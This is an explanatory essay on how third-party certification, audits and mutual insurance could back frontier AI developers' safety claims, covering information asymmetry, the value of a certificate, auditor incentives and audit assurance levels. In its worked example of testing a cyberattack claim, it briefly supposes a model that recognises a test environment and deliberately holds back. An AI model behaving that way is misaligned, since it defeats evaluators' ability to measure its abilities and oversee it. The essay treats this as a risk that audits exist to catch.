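# Mutual insurance and third-party certification of AI developers' safety claims

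## Why developers' safety claims need outside backing

Companies that train large AI models usually publish some account of how safe those models are, and they commonly claim that a new model passed their own safety tests before release. Outsiders have few ways to check this claim, but two arrangements from other industries might help. In third-party certification, an independent body examines a claim and issues a formal statement if the claim holds. In mutual insurance, companies jointly own an insurer and all contribute when one of them causes a loss. Certification of AI systems has begun, while mutual insurance among AI developers is still a proposal.

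The safety claims that matter most here come from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose models at or near the current highest level of capability. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or bank, that uses an AI system in its own operations or services.

### What lies behind "this model passed our safety tests"

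A hospital that reads a developer's safety claim before buying access to a model cannot tell how many tests the developer ran, which results it left out, or whether it tested the version it is selling. A regulator may be able to demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for, and it cannot easily tell how much computing power the developer used for training or whether the developer is already using a more capable model internally. Someone the model later injures is in an even weaker position, because they may have to show that the developer was careless to win damages, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

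AI developers know much more about the risks of their models than their customers do, which economists call an information asymmetry. A developer may have watched a model fail forty tests, while its customer has read only about the ten it passed. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish two kinds of hidden product qualities. Outsiders can discover "credence attributes", such as whether a system is biased, only at great cost or by observing it repeatedly. They cannot discover "Potemkin attributes" however long they observe, because identifying these takes inside information. The thoroughness of a developer's testing is a Potemkin attribute, so a customer's long, trouble-free use of a model cannot establish whether the developer's claims about that testing were true.

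Fear of lawsuits keeps developers honest and careful only up to the value of what they own. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages it might cause. A developer with $20 billion in assets, for example, has nothing further to lose once an accident has cost it $20 billion. Suppose this developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the developer only $100 million. If it cost $200 million a year, the developer would not buy it, even though it would save everyone else $400 million a year in expected losses.

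Judgment-proofness is the standard reason for making insurance compulsory. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds other reasons that he finds in the AI industry, including the race for market share and young companies' tendency to neglect rare disasters. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance and would profit from a larger market for them. He reports that AIUC did not pay for this research, but the commercial interest still matters because he and his colleagues there have made much of the published case for a mutual of frontier developers.

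Insurance has two familiar weaknesses, both of which arise because the insurer knows less than the developer. Moral hazard means that a party has less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss, as when a developer with full cover for data leaks puts off an expensive security upgrade. Adverse selection means that riskier parties tend to buy cover and safer ones tend to leave when the insurer cannot tell them apart. If every developer pays the same premium, the careful ones find it too high for their level of risk and drop out. An insurer that could see everything the developer sees would charge for each risk as it arose.

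### Audits, certificates and accreditation

An audit is an examination of the evidence for a claim. For the claim about safety tests, an auditor might read the complete test logs, rerun a sample of the tests and confirm that the released model is the one the developer tested. A certificate is an independent body's formal statement that a developer has met a named claim or standard, within a stated scope and period. The body that issues it is the certifier, whether or not it does the audit itself. Accreditation is a higher authority's approval of the certifier, which that authority can withdraw.

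Connecticut law allows the state's consumer-protection department to approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private certifiers that assess AI developers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The developer would typically choose and pay its certifier, which the Institute considers a serious flaw. The state's accreditation of certifiers therefore matters a great deal, because the developers who pay them don't want them to become strict.

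Cihon and colleagues draw on management research to describe two ways a certificate can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is inaccurate. For example, a developer may have an excellent written testing procedure that the certifier has read but nobody in the company follows. In "means-ends decoupling", the certificate is accurate, but its criteria don't address the risk that matters. A model might meet every criterion on a list about offensive language when the serious danger is that it can break into computer networks. Better auditing fixes the first problem but not the second, which comes from a badly chosen standard.

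Certification in other fields gives some grounds for hope. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices in place and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. Other studies in the same review found that firms with higher revenues tend to put a standard into practice rather than adopt it for show, apparently because they can afford to. Frontier developers have the money, but there may be no one able to test their claims, since the review described methods for verifying AI safety and security as still under development in 2021.

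The paper draws several conditions for an honest certificate from this research. Assessors should be qualified and independent, and they should return repeatedly because the findings of a single visit go out of date. They should collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork. Failing the assessment should do substantial harm to the applicant's reputation or business. A certifier can arrange the visits and the evidence by itself, but it has much less control over the consequences of failure, and an insurer could help with those.

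### Who owns the insurer

Insurers differ in who funds them and who keeps the surplus. A stock insurer belongs to outside investors, who want premiums to exceed claims. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who share its surpluses and losses. If claims exceed premiums in a bad year, a mutual may demand an extra payment from its members, known as a call. A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

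A pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, gives outsiders little backing for a developer's safety claims because the money stays within one corporate group and a subsidiary is in no position to discipline its parent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way and expects the major AI companies to do the same for catastrophes if ordinary insurers refuse to cover them.

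Trout's case for a mutual starts from benefits that no single developer can keep to itself. A company that funds safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit. Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt every reactor operator, and a comparable AI accident would hurt every developer, yet each would rather leave the precautions to the others. An insurer that covers all of them saves money whenever any of them becomes safer, so it has a reason to fund the research and enforce the precautions. A stock insurer covering the whole industry would have that reason too. Trout prefers a mutual partly because he thinks commercial insurers are unwilling to cover AI catastrophes, and partly because he thinks mutuals have the best record of combining supervision with lasting financial protection. One objection is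 that the insurer's owners would be the companies it is supposed to supervise. Trout answers that no single policyholder would control the board, but this is a better safeguard against one member's misconduct than against lax standards that suit every member.

### What a certificate and a policy add to each other

A certificate shows what a third party checked, but it doesn't compensate victims. Under an insurance policy, the insurer has to pay if the risk turns out worse than expected, though the policy by itself gives the public little detail about the model.

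An insurer might want the certificate so that it can base the premium on whether a safeguard is working. Suppose the law requires the developer with $20 billion in assets to insure the full $100 billion, and some insurer could bear such a loss. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer saves $500 million in premiums by spending $200 million on the safeguard, so it installs it. But the insurer can offer the lower premium only if it knows that the safeguard is in place and working, which it can learn from a trustworthy certificate. If it cannot find out, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer gains nothing from the safeguard. The developer then has less reason to take care than it had without insurance.

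The size of the policy also matters. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to a policy limit of $50 million. A policy that small would hardly change the developer's calculation, since the developer, and then the victims once its assets ran out, would still bear almost the whole loss.

Insurance can make a failed audit expensive. AIUC sells both audits and insurance. According to Fortune (2025), its audit standard, AIUC-1, covers products such as AI sales agents, and co-founder Rune Kvist hopes that systems that pass will get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. An insurer that gives a discount for a worthless certificate loses money, so it has a reason to examine the certifier, which few customers have. That reason applies only to losses the policy covers, so if the policy excludes catastrophes,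 the insurer has no stake in whether the certifier checked for them properly.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, legal and policy scholars who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout wrote his 2026 article partly as a reply to them. He concedes that liability insurance pays for what can be proved in court, so an insurer sometimes gets better value from lawyers than from safety engineers. After some cyberattacks, he writes, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He wants laws on disclosure and a clearer assignment of liability to remove this incentive. He also argues that crude pricing is better than none, because premiums that rise with the scale of a company's activity discourage reckless expansion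 even when the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. That is plausible for an industry racing to grow, but it does not answer Schwarcz and Wolff's objection, because such pricing would not reward a developer for buying safeguards.

### From a fire mutual to a mutual for AI developers

Advocates of AI insurance often start with the Philadelphia Contributionship of 1752. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit it to Benjamin Franklin and present it as America's first fire insurance mutual and as a model of insurance that encouraged brick building and fire prevention. All three have worked for AIUC, two of them as founders.

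Anyone planning a mutual can learn from the failures that preceded the Philadelphia Contributionship. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*, an earlier mutual in Charleston collapsed in 1740, five years after its foundation, when one great fire produced more claims than it could meet. Insurers now call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Franklin's volunteer fire brigade then considered its own scheme but gave it up in 1751 because its membership was too small to raise enough capital. The Contributionship succeeded with a larger group. Its seventy-five initial subscribers agreed to be "equal Sharers" in its losses as well as its gains, according to the deed reproduced in *Insurance*, a history of the company.

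The Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer, inspected buildings from early on. A surveyor reported on each building, and the board then decided how much cover to give and at what rate, according to Philadelphia Architects and Buildings' *The Philadelphia Contributionship*. Owners of chemists' shops and malthouses paid more. The company's well-known pressure to build in brick came later, when it began refusing wooden houses after 1769. By 1781 it was also refusing houses with shade trees, and members who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival mutual in 1784 that would insure such houses.

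A mutual of frontier developers would have fewer members than the fire brigade that gave up, and their risks would be more closely linked than those of houses on different streets, because a weakness in a widely used training method could appear in several companies' models at once. As the quarrel over the trees showed, members who dislike a safety rule can also leave, unless the law or their customers require them to belong.

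Modern work on the subject comes from research on certification and on insurance. Cihon and colleagues (2021) reviewed certification schemes under development at the European Commission and the engineering body IEEE, and one that Malta had already launched. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed that developers should be liable for catastrophic AI accidents without proof of fault, up to a cap, and should have to carry insurance. He pointed to the example of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of American nuclear utilities. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. The institute once helped bring about the dismissal of a utility's chief executive by passing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. The episode is good evidence that an industry body can discipline a member,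 but this one also had a government regulator behind it, and Trout lists the constant threat of regulation among the reasons the arrangement worked.

In 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman suggested in Lawfare and Oxford Law Blogs making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. The developers would share losses without forming an insurer, and would have reason to watch one another and share safety techniques. Trout's December 2025 paper recommended mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks only, with rules designed to encourage a specialised insurer or mutual and bar pure captives.

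*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), whose lead author is again at AIUC, is more tentative. It calls a mutual promising and lists it beside catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops as possible parts of a solution. Its co-authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the report says authorship implies no endorsement by their employers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, with Trout and Kvist, September 2026) makes the most direct appeal for a mutual. It proposes one that enforces standards, reviews its members' incidents and pools money for safety research. It argues that the courts cannot do this work because most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

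As of December 2026, AI developers and deployers can buy audits and modest amounts of AI insurance, and a Connecticut law allows the state to approve certifiers. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Frontier developers do not appear to have formed a mutual insurer.

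## How much a certificate or an insurance policy tells an outsider

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot break into a power company's network. The announcement could mislead a customer in three ways. The developer may have seen the model break into such a network in testing and kept quiet. The announcement may be true today, but the developer may loosen a safeguard next month to make the model faster. Or the developer may have tested honestly and missed the danger, so nobody knows about it.

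Economists call a developer's concealed test result hidden information, which causes adverse selection. They call the developer's unobserved later conduct hidden action, which causes moral hazard. A danger that nobody has discovered causes neither problem, because the developer knows no more about it than its insurer does.

A certificate helps most against concealment, because an auditor can read test logs that the developer doesn't publish. It gives less protection against carelessness after certification, which insurance can discourage if the developer pays more when it takes fewer precautions. Insurance can also compensate people harmed by a danger that nobody foresaw.

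### Lemons and signals

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden information can ruin a market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof and Michael Spence shares of that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

In his numerical example, put into dollars, cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold, but only the owner knows its quality. If the price is $1,000, owners keep the cars they value at more than that, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, and no buyer will pay $1,000 for it. If the price drops to $750, more owners withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only about $560 to a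 buyer. The average car on offer is always worth three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

AI models do sell, because customers can see how capable they are. But customers can't see how carefully a developer tested its model, so Akerlof's argument applies to the testing. A developer that spends an extra $200 million on testing can't charge more for it, so it is tempted to spend the money on something customers can see.

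Akerlof showed that a used-car market can collapse when owners know more than buyers about the quality of each car. If they don't, the cars still sell at a price that reflects average quality. A model with a danger that nobody has discovered can therefore sell well, and the people it later harms may have had no part in the sale.

Akerlof's remedies for markets where buyers cannot judge quality include guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk of poor quality. A developer that could not pay the damages from a catastrophe would need an insurer to back its guarantee against one. Akerlof also warned that the institutions that solve the quality problem tend to concentrate power, which has bad consequences. A single mutual covering every frontier developer would hold that kind of power.

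Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that people can prove their quality by doing something expensive only if it costs the better ones less. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2. Education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the education if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. The less productive ones don't get it if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though the education in this example teaches them nothing useful.

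A safety certificate can help customers tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose it brings in $100 million of extra profit before the cost of getting it. A careful developer might spend $40 million on the audit, while a careless one would have to spend $150 million rebuilding its safeguards first, so only the careful developer applies. But if the certificate requires only a set of written policies, which a consultant can draft for $1 million, both apply and customers can't use it to tell them apart.

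Spence also found that raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 puts a greater burden on workers without sorting them any better, so a more burdensome certificate isn't necessarily more informative. He found too that a requirement can persist even when everyone meets it. If employers assume that anyone without the qualification is less productive, every worker may get it, and employers then learn nothing from it about any of them.

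Spence's signaling model leaves out reputation because it describes job seekers, who are numerous and seldom return to the market. Frontier developers are few and release models often. A developer that customers catch lying about one model will find it harder to sell the next, so it has some reason to be honest even without a costly signal.

### When silence gives a developer away

Developers could also publish their test results voluntarily. In theory, disclosure by careful developers puts pressure on the rest, because customers start to suspect those that publish nothing.

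Suppose five developers have a 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. Customers know the range but not which developer is which, so they assume 3 percent for each. The developers at 1 and 2 percent therefore gain by proving their figures. Once they do, customers know that the other three average 4 percent, so the developer at 3 percent proves its figure too. The remaining two average 4.5 percent, so the developer at 4 percent also discloses, and customers can work out that the last one is at 5 percent. Economists call this unravelling.

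Unravelling requires proof that is cheap and impossible to fake. If proving a figure costs a developer as much as looking 0.8 percentage points riskier, the developer at 4 percent stays silent, because disclosure would improve its standing by only half a point. Customers then cannot distinguish it from the developer at 5 percent. A press release does not meet the second requirement, but a certificate from a good certifier may.

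Customers also have to know that the silent developer has a result to hide. Otherwise, its silence could mean that it never ran the test, and a developer that expects bad news has a reason not to run it. A certifier can remove this doubt by requiring a fixed set of tests. Finally, customers have to notice the silence and have no innocent explanation for it. AI developers often have one, because publishing the details of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. An auditor who reads the confidential material and publishes only the conclusion removes much of that excuse.

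### What a pass is worth

The value of a certificate depends heavily on how often the certifier passes false claims. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer's safety claim has a 60 percent chance of being true, and the certifier passes 95 percent of true claims. Among 100 such claims, 60 are true and 57 of those pass. If the certifier also passes 30 percent of false claims, 12 of the 40 false ones pass. Of the 69 claims that pass, 57 are true, so a pass raises the outsider's confidence from 60 percent to about 83 percent. If the certifier instead passes 80 percent of false claims, 32 false ones pass. Only 57 of the 89 passing claims are true, so a pass raises confidence to 64 percent.

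The general formula is Bayes' rule, where *f* is the share of false claims that pass:

P(true, given a pass) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × *f*)

Both certifiers treat honest developers equally well, so the satisfaction of honest clients is not evidence that a certifier is strict. The lenient certifier may also attract worse clients. If only 40 percent of the claims that developers bring to it are true, an outsider who sees a pass can be only 44 percent confident that the claim is true, which is less than their confidence in an average developer's claim before seeing any certificate.

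A second certificate helps if the second certifier makes different mistakes from the first. If two certifiers each pass 30 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, only 9 percent of false claims would pass both, and passing both would raise confidence in a claim to about 94 percent. If both certifiers rely on the same documents from the developer, the second certificate may add almost nothing.

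Outsiders will struggle to learn a certifier's true rate of false passes, especially for deliberate lies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, which grade how deeply an audit goes. Auditors at the lower levels depend more on what the company tells them, and only those at the highest level can rule out serious deception. According to the paper, whose many co-authors include two from AIUC, the two highest levels are not yet feasible. A certifier today might therefore catch most honest mistakes and still miss most well-planned lies. An outsider who fears concealment should use the false-pass rate for lies in the formula, and that rate may be closer to 80 percent than to 30.

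### Making a false certificate unprofitable

A developer gains nothing on average by lying if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from a false certificate. Suppose the certificate brings in $500 million and the chance of detection is 20 percent. If the developer keeps the $500 million even when caught, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion. If the developer loses it when caught, the penalty need only exceed $2 billion.

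When detection is unlikely, the penalty needed to deter a developer can be more than it is able to pay. At a 2 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $25 billion, which a developer with $20 billion in assets could not pay. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed, so better auditing can substitute for larger fines that could not be collected.

Higher penalties may also lead auditors to check less. Suppose a thorough audit costs $10 million and always exposes a lie, and the auditor earns $50 million for each lie exposed. Thorough audits break even when one claim in five is false. If developers lie less often than that, auditors stop checking, and lying becomes attractive again. Lying therefore settles at one claim in five, whatever the penalty. If a developer gains $500 million from lying, auditors check 20 percent of claims when the penalty is $2.5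 billion and only 10 percent when it is $5 billion.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies this reasoning to AI models trained to audit other models, calls the result the "paradox of penalties". The paradox arises when auditors can keep changing how often they check, and a rule that fixes the number of thorough audits in advance removes it. The paper adds that someone who cannot commit to such a rule can hand the checking to a supervisor with separate rewards, though the supervisor might then collude with the party being inspected.

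Formal models may also assume that auditors know more than they would in practice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models inspections of whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI model. It assumes that the auditor knows the AI model's relevant characteristics, for example from official registries. A certifier of safety claims would have to get much of that knowledge from the developer it is checking.

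### What an outsider can read from a policy

An outsider can judge an insurance policy as they would a certificate, by how differently the insurer would have treated an unsafe developer. In the earlier example, a safeguard halves a developer's 1 percent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which cuts the fair premium on a $100 billion policy from $1 billion to $500 million. An insurer that wrongly believes the safeguard is in place loses $500 million a year on average, so it can justify spending tens of millions to check. If the policy limit is $50 million, the fair premiums are $500,000 and $250,000, so the same mistake loses the insurer $250,000 a year on average, less than the cost of a $1 million investigation.

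A low premium is therefore good evidence that somebody with money at stake looked closely if the policy is for $100 billion, but weak evidence if it is for $50 million. A flat premium is no evidence of safety because safe and unsafe developers pay the same, so an outsider who was 60 percent confident that a developer was safe should stay at 60 percent.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, can act as a signal in Spence's sense because it costs a safer developer less. A $1 billion deductible costs the developer with the safeguard about $5 million a year on average and the one without it about $10 million. The signal works only for developers that could pay the $1 billion.

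A low premium may reflect competition among insurers more than a developer's safety. Trout reports that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers underpricing risks to win market share. Outsiders also have to know the premium and the coverage limit to learn anything from them.

A large policy limit gives the insurer a strong reason to investigate, but it also increases moral hazard. Trout lists tools that insurers use to reduce it, including deductibles, monitoring and refusing claims from policyholders who broke the terms. Monitoring can give outsiders some assurance about the months between audits. Refusing claims deters carelessness, but it could leave victims unpaid after the accidents in which the developer behaved worst.

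Compulsory membership in a mutual would keep safer developers from leaving, but outsiders could then learn nothing about a developer from its membership and would have to rely on its individual premium and conditions. Akerlof described how voluntary insurance can lose its lower-risk customers, citing a 1956 survey in which 63 percent of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. He attributed the gap to higher premiums, which drive away healthier applicants until insurers can no longer offer a policy at any price. He therefore argued for public medical insurance for the elderly, because everyone might be willing to pay the average cost of a policy that no private company could afford to sell.

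### Dangers that nobody has found

An honest certifier can pass a dangerous model if the available tests miss the danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models what happens when tests suddenly become much worse at detecting capabilities above a certain level, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design new ones. The chance that the tests never detected that the model had crossed the danger threshold was about 10 percent in one scenario and 40 percent in another with a different detection rate. These numbers come from assumed detection rates, not real tests, but they suggest that a certifier's record with older models may overstate how well it will do with more capable ones. The certifier can still state exactly which tests it ran, so that outsiders know what it didn't examine.

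An insurer facing the same unknown danger has to guess at a premium, so outsiders learn little from the premium beyond the insurer's opinion. The policy can still compensate victims if it covers the loss and the insurer has enough money.

### Paying auditors to stay alert

Auditors choose how much to invest in catching unsafe developers, and the way a government pays them affects that choice. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment schemes in a model with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Thorough auditors have higher costs and catch 60 percent of unsafe companies in the main example, while lax auditors catch none. The government cannot tell them apart in advance, but companies can see how thorough their auditor is before deciding how safe to be. Skipping safety work speeds a company up, but a company that an auditor catches must slow to half the speed of a safe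 one.

Under the "bounty" scheme, the government pays auditors only for catching unsafe companies. Under the "vigilant" scheme, it pays every auditor but takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. The table applies the paper's formulas to its main example, in which the payment is 1.2 and being thorough costs an auditor 1.

| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough auditor's profit | Bounty: lax auditor's profit | Vigilant: thorough auditor's profit | Vigilant: lax auditor's profit |
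|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because companies behave well when an auditor is thorough, which leaves the auditor with nobody to catch and no income. Auditors then become lax, and companies become unsafe again. Bova et al. (2024), in the journal version of *Both eyes open*, report that a larger bounty doesn't help and that adding bounties to the vigilant scheme makes it less effective.

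The vigilant scheme rewards thoroughness when companies adjust their behaviour to the auditor, as the last row shows, but not when companies are always safe, because a lax auditor then has nothing to miss and keeps the whole payment. In the simulations, some auditors therefore grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns.

Strict auditing also has a drawback in the model. A detection rate of about 60 percent was best for society in the main example, because higher rates slowed companies down even where the benefits of speed outweighed the risks. Bova and colleagues find that this objection is much weaker when accidents do enough harm to people outside the industry, and such harm is the main worry about frontier AI.

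The vigilant scheme is less promising for the frontier industry because it has few developers and catastrophes are rare. In the journal version, the scheme worked less well with about 10 AI companies than with 50. The government would also rely on monitoring accidents to discover what auditors missed, so a lax auditor could collect payments for years before a catastrophe exposed it. To find failures sooner, the government would need to inspect some companies itself or repeat a sample of audits.

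Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors who treat them favourably, which field studies of client-paid auditors can test. Pressure from customers might counteract this incentive to be lenient. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, AI companies and regulators, and finds that regulators do their job if users trust AI systems only when the regulators are effective, provided that regulation isn't too expensive. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly, and finds that unsafe development can persist when punishment is weak, so customers' vigilance can't replace penalties. Customers can reward strict certifiers only if they can recognise them, which requires somebody to publish how often each certifier has passed claims that later turned out to be false.

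## Turning a safety claim into something an auditor can test

Nobody can prove that a certifier passed a false safety claim if the claim was too vague to be false. "Our model is safe" leaves out which version is safe, what it is safe against, and what evidence would count against the claim. The wording matters because auditors start from it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical safety capabilities and safeguards.

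### From a vague claim to a testable one

Suppose a developer announces that nobody can use its new model to attack a power company. The developer and an auditor can turn this into a testable claim in seven steps. The figures in this example are fictional.

1. Name the system and version. The announcement could refer to the model alone, to the product with its safety filters, or to a more permissive version that the developer's staff use. The developer chooses version 3.2 as it sells it to the public, with the filters and tools in place on 1 February 2027.

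2. State the claim and its threshold. No auditor can prove "nobody can". The developer instead claims that the model will break into a replica of a power company's network in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, even when a skilled tester spends a day trying to get round the filters.

3. List the evidence that would sink the claim. The list includes any successful break-in during the audit, any earlier success that the developer left out of its own report, and any sign that the model recognised the replica and held back. Agreeing on the list beforehand makes it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

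4. Agree access. The auditor needs the public product, a copy with the filters switched off, the model's written reasoning, and the logs of the developer's own tests. It also needs a way to confirm that customers get the version it is testing.

5. Test. The model fails in all 300 attempts with the filters on. If its true success rate were 1 percent, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. A single success would have raised the upper limit to about 1.6 percent and sunk the claim. With the filters off, the model succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts.

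6. Report the remaining uncertainty. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. A power company that expects persistent attackers might want a threshold of 0.1 percent, but the auditor would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to support it, which would take ten times as much of the testers' time. The auditor should also say how the replica differs from a real network and whether its testers were as skilled as a hostile government's hackers.

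7. Set an expiry date. The finding lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, filters or tools. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The developer can now announce: "In 300 day-long attempts, skilled testers could not get version 3.2, with its public filters and tools, to break into a replica of a power company's network. The auditor is 95 percent confident that the success rate in such attempts is below 1 percent. Without the filters, the model usually succeeded. This finding expires on 1 October 2027, or earlier if we change the model, filters or tools." This claim is less reassuring than the original, but the power company can decide whether the result is good enough, and another tester could show that the claim is wrong.

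### Models, safeguards, security and procedures

A claim about a model's behaviour concerns what the model does, or could do, when given a task, while a claim about safeguards concerns whatever stands between the model and harm, such as filters or account monitoring. In the example, the model could usually break into the network, but the filters stopped it. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cyber tests use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying ability. A bad result in such a test shows how much depends on the safeguards, not that the public product is dangerous.

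Security claims are about whether someone could steal or tamper with a model. A thief could run a stolen model without its filters, so the power company's protection also depends on how well the developer guards its computers. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An auditor can test security by trying to break in and checking which employees can copy the model.

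A company might make a claim about its own procedures, such as that no model goes on sale until the safety team approves it. The auditor would check the records of past releases for that approval, and would ask staff whether anyone had overruled the safety team or pressured it to agree.

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still leave readers with a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. The auditor may examine the best-known product while staff use a riskier model internally. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when an agent combines several harmless-looking steps into an attack. Or the public service may be secure while the computers that store the model are exposed. Brundage and colleagues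 therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing power, because a large undisclosed training run could produce its riskiest model.

### Why it isn't enough for a company to follow its own rules

Frontier developers publish frameworks that describe how they will test models and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but a less demanding framework is easier to follow. A developer that promises ten tests before each release and runs nine would fail the audit, while one that promises two and runs both would pass, despite doing much less testing.

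Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, makes this objection to a New York law that makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework. She wants auditors to check whether the developer followed its framework, repeat its tests of what the model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is good enough. In the power-company example, the last task would include asking whether a 1 percent threshold is strict enough. Schwab considers this task arguably the most important of the four and the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists.

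The frameworks leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability. The company says it has strengthened the requirements behind this phrase, but an auditor who only checks compliance would still have to accept the company's view of what is sufficient.

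Weak frameworks may be worth tolerating for a while. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares companies' early commitments to the first version of a product. These commitments are often vague and poorly justified, but companies can test and improve them much faster than researchers could produce a finished standard. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. That seems reasonable for a company's own planning, but a customer or insurer has to rely on the current version. A certifier could publish separate verdicts on whether the company followed its rules and whether the rules were strict enough, so that an ambitious developer with one lapse doesn't look worse than one that promised almost nothing.

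### How deep the audit went

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a claim after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference visible.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor can detect | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
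| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; interviews across the company | At least several months | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
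| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The power company can infer from an AAL-1 report that outsiders spent some weeks on this product and found no glaring problem. It should infer little about the developer's other models, and it has to assume that the developer told the truth. It can infer from an AAL-2 report that the developer ran the tests it described and didn't report only the good results, provided that the auditor's samples were representative and nobody set out to deceive the auditor.

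At AAL-3 the conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who thinks the developer would cheat at any opportunity still shouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for people who distrust the developer that much. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with AI safety standards.

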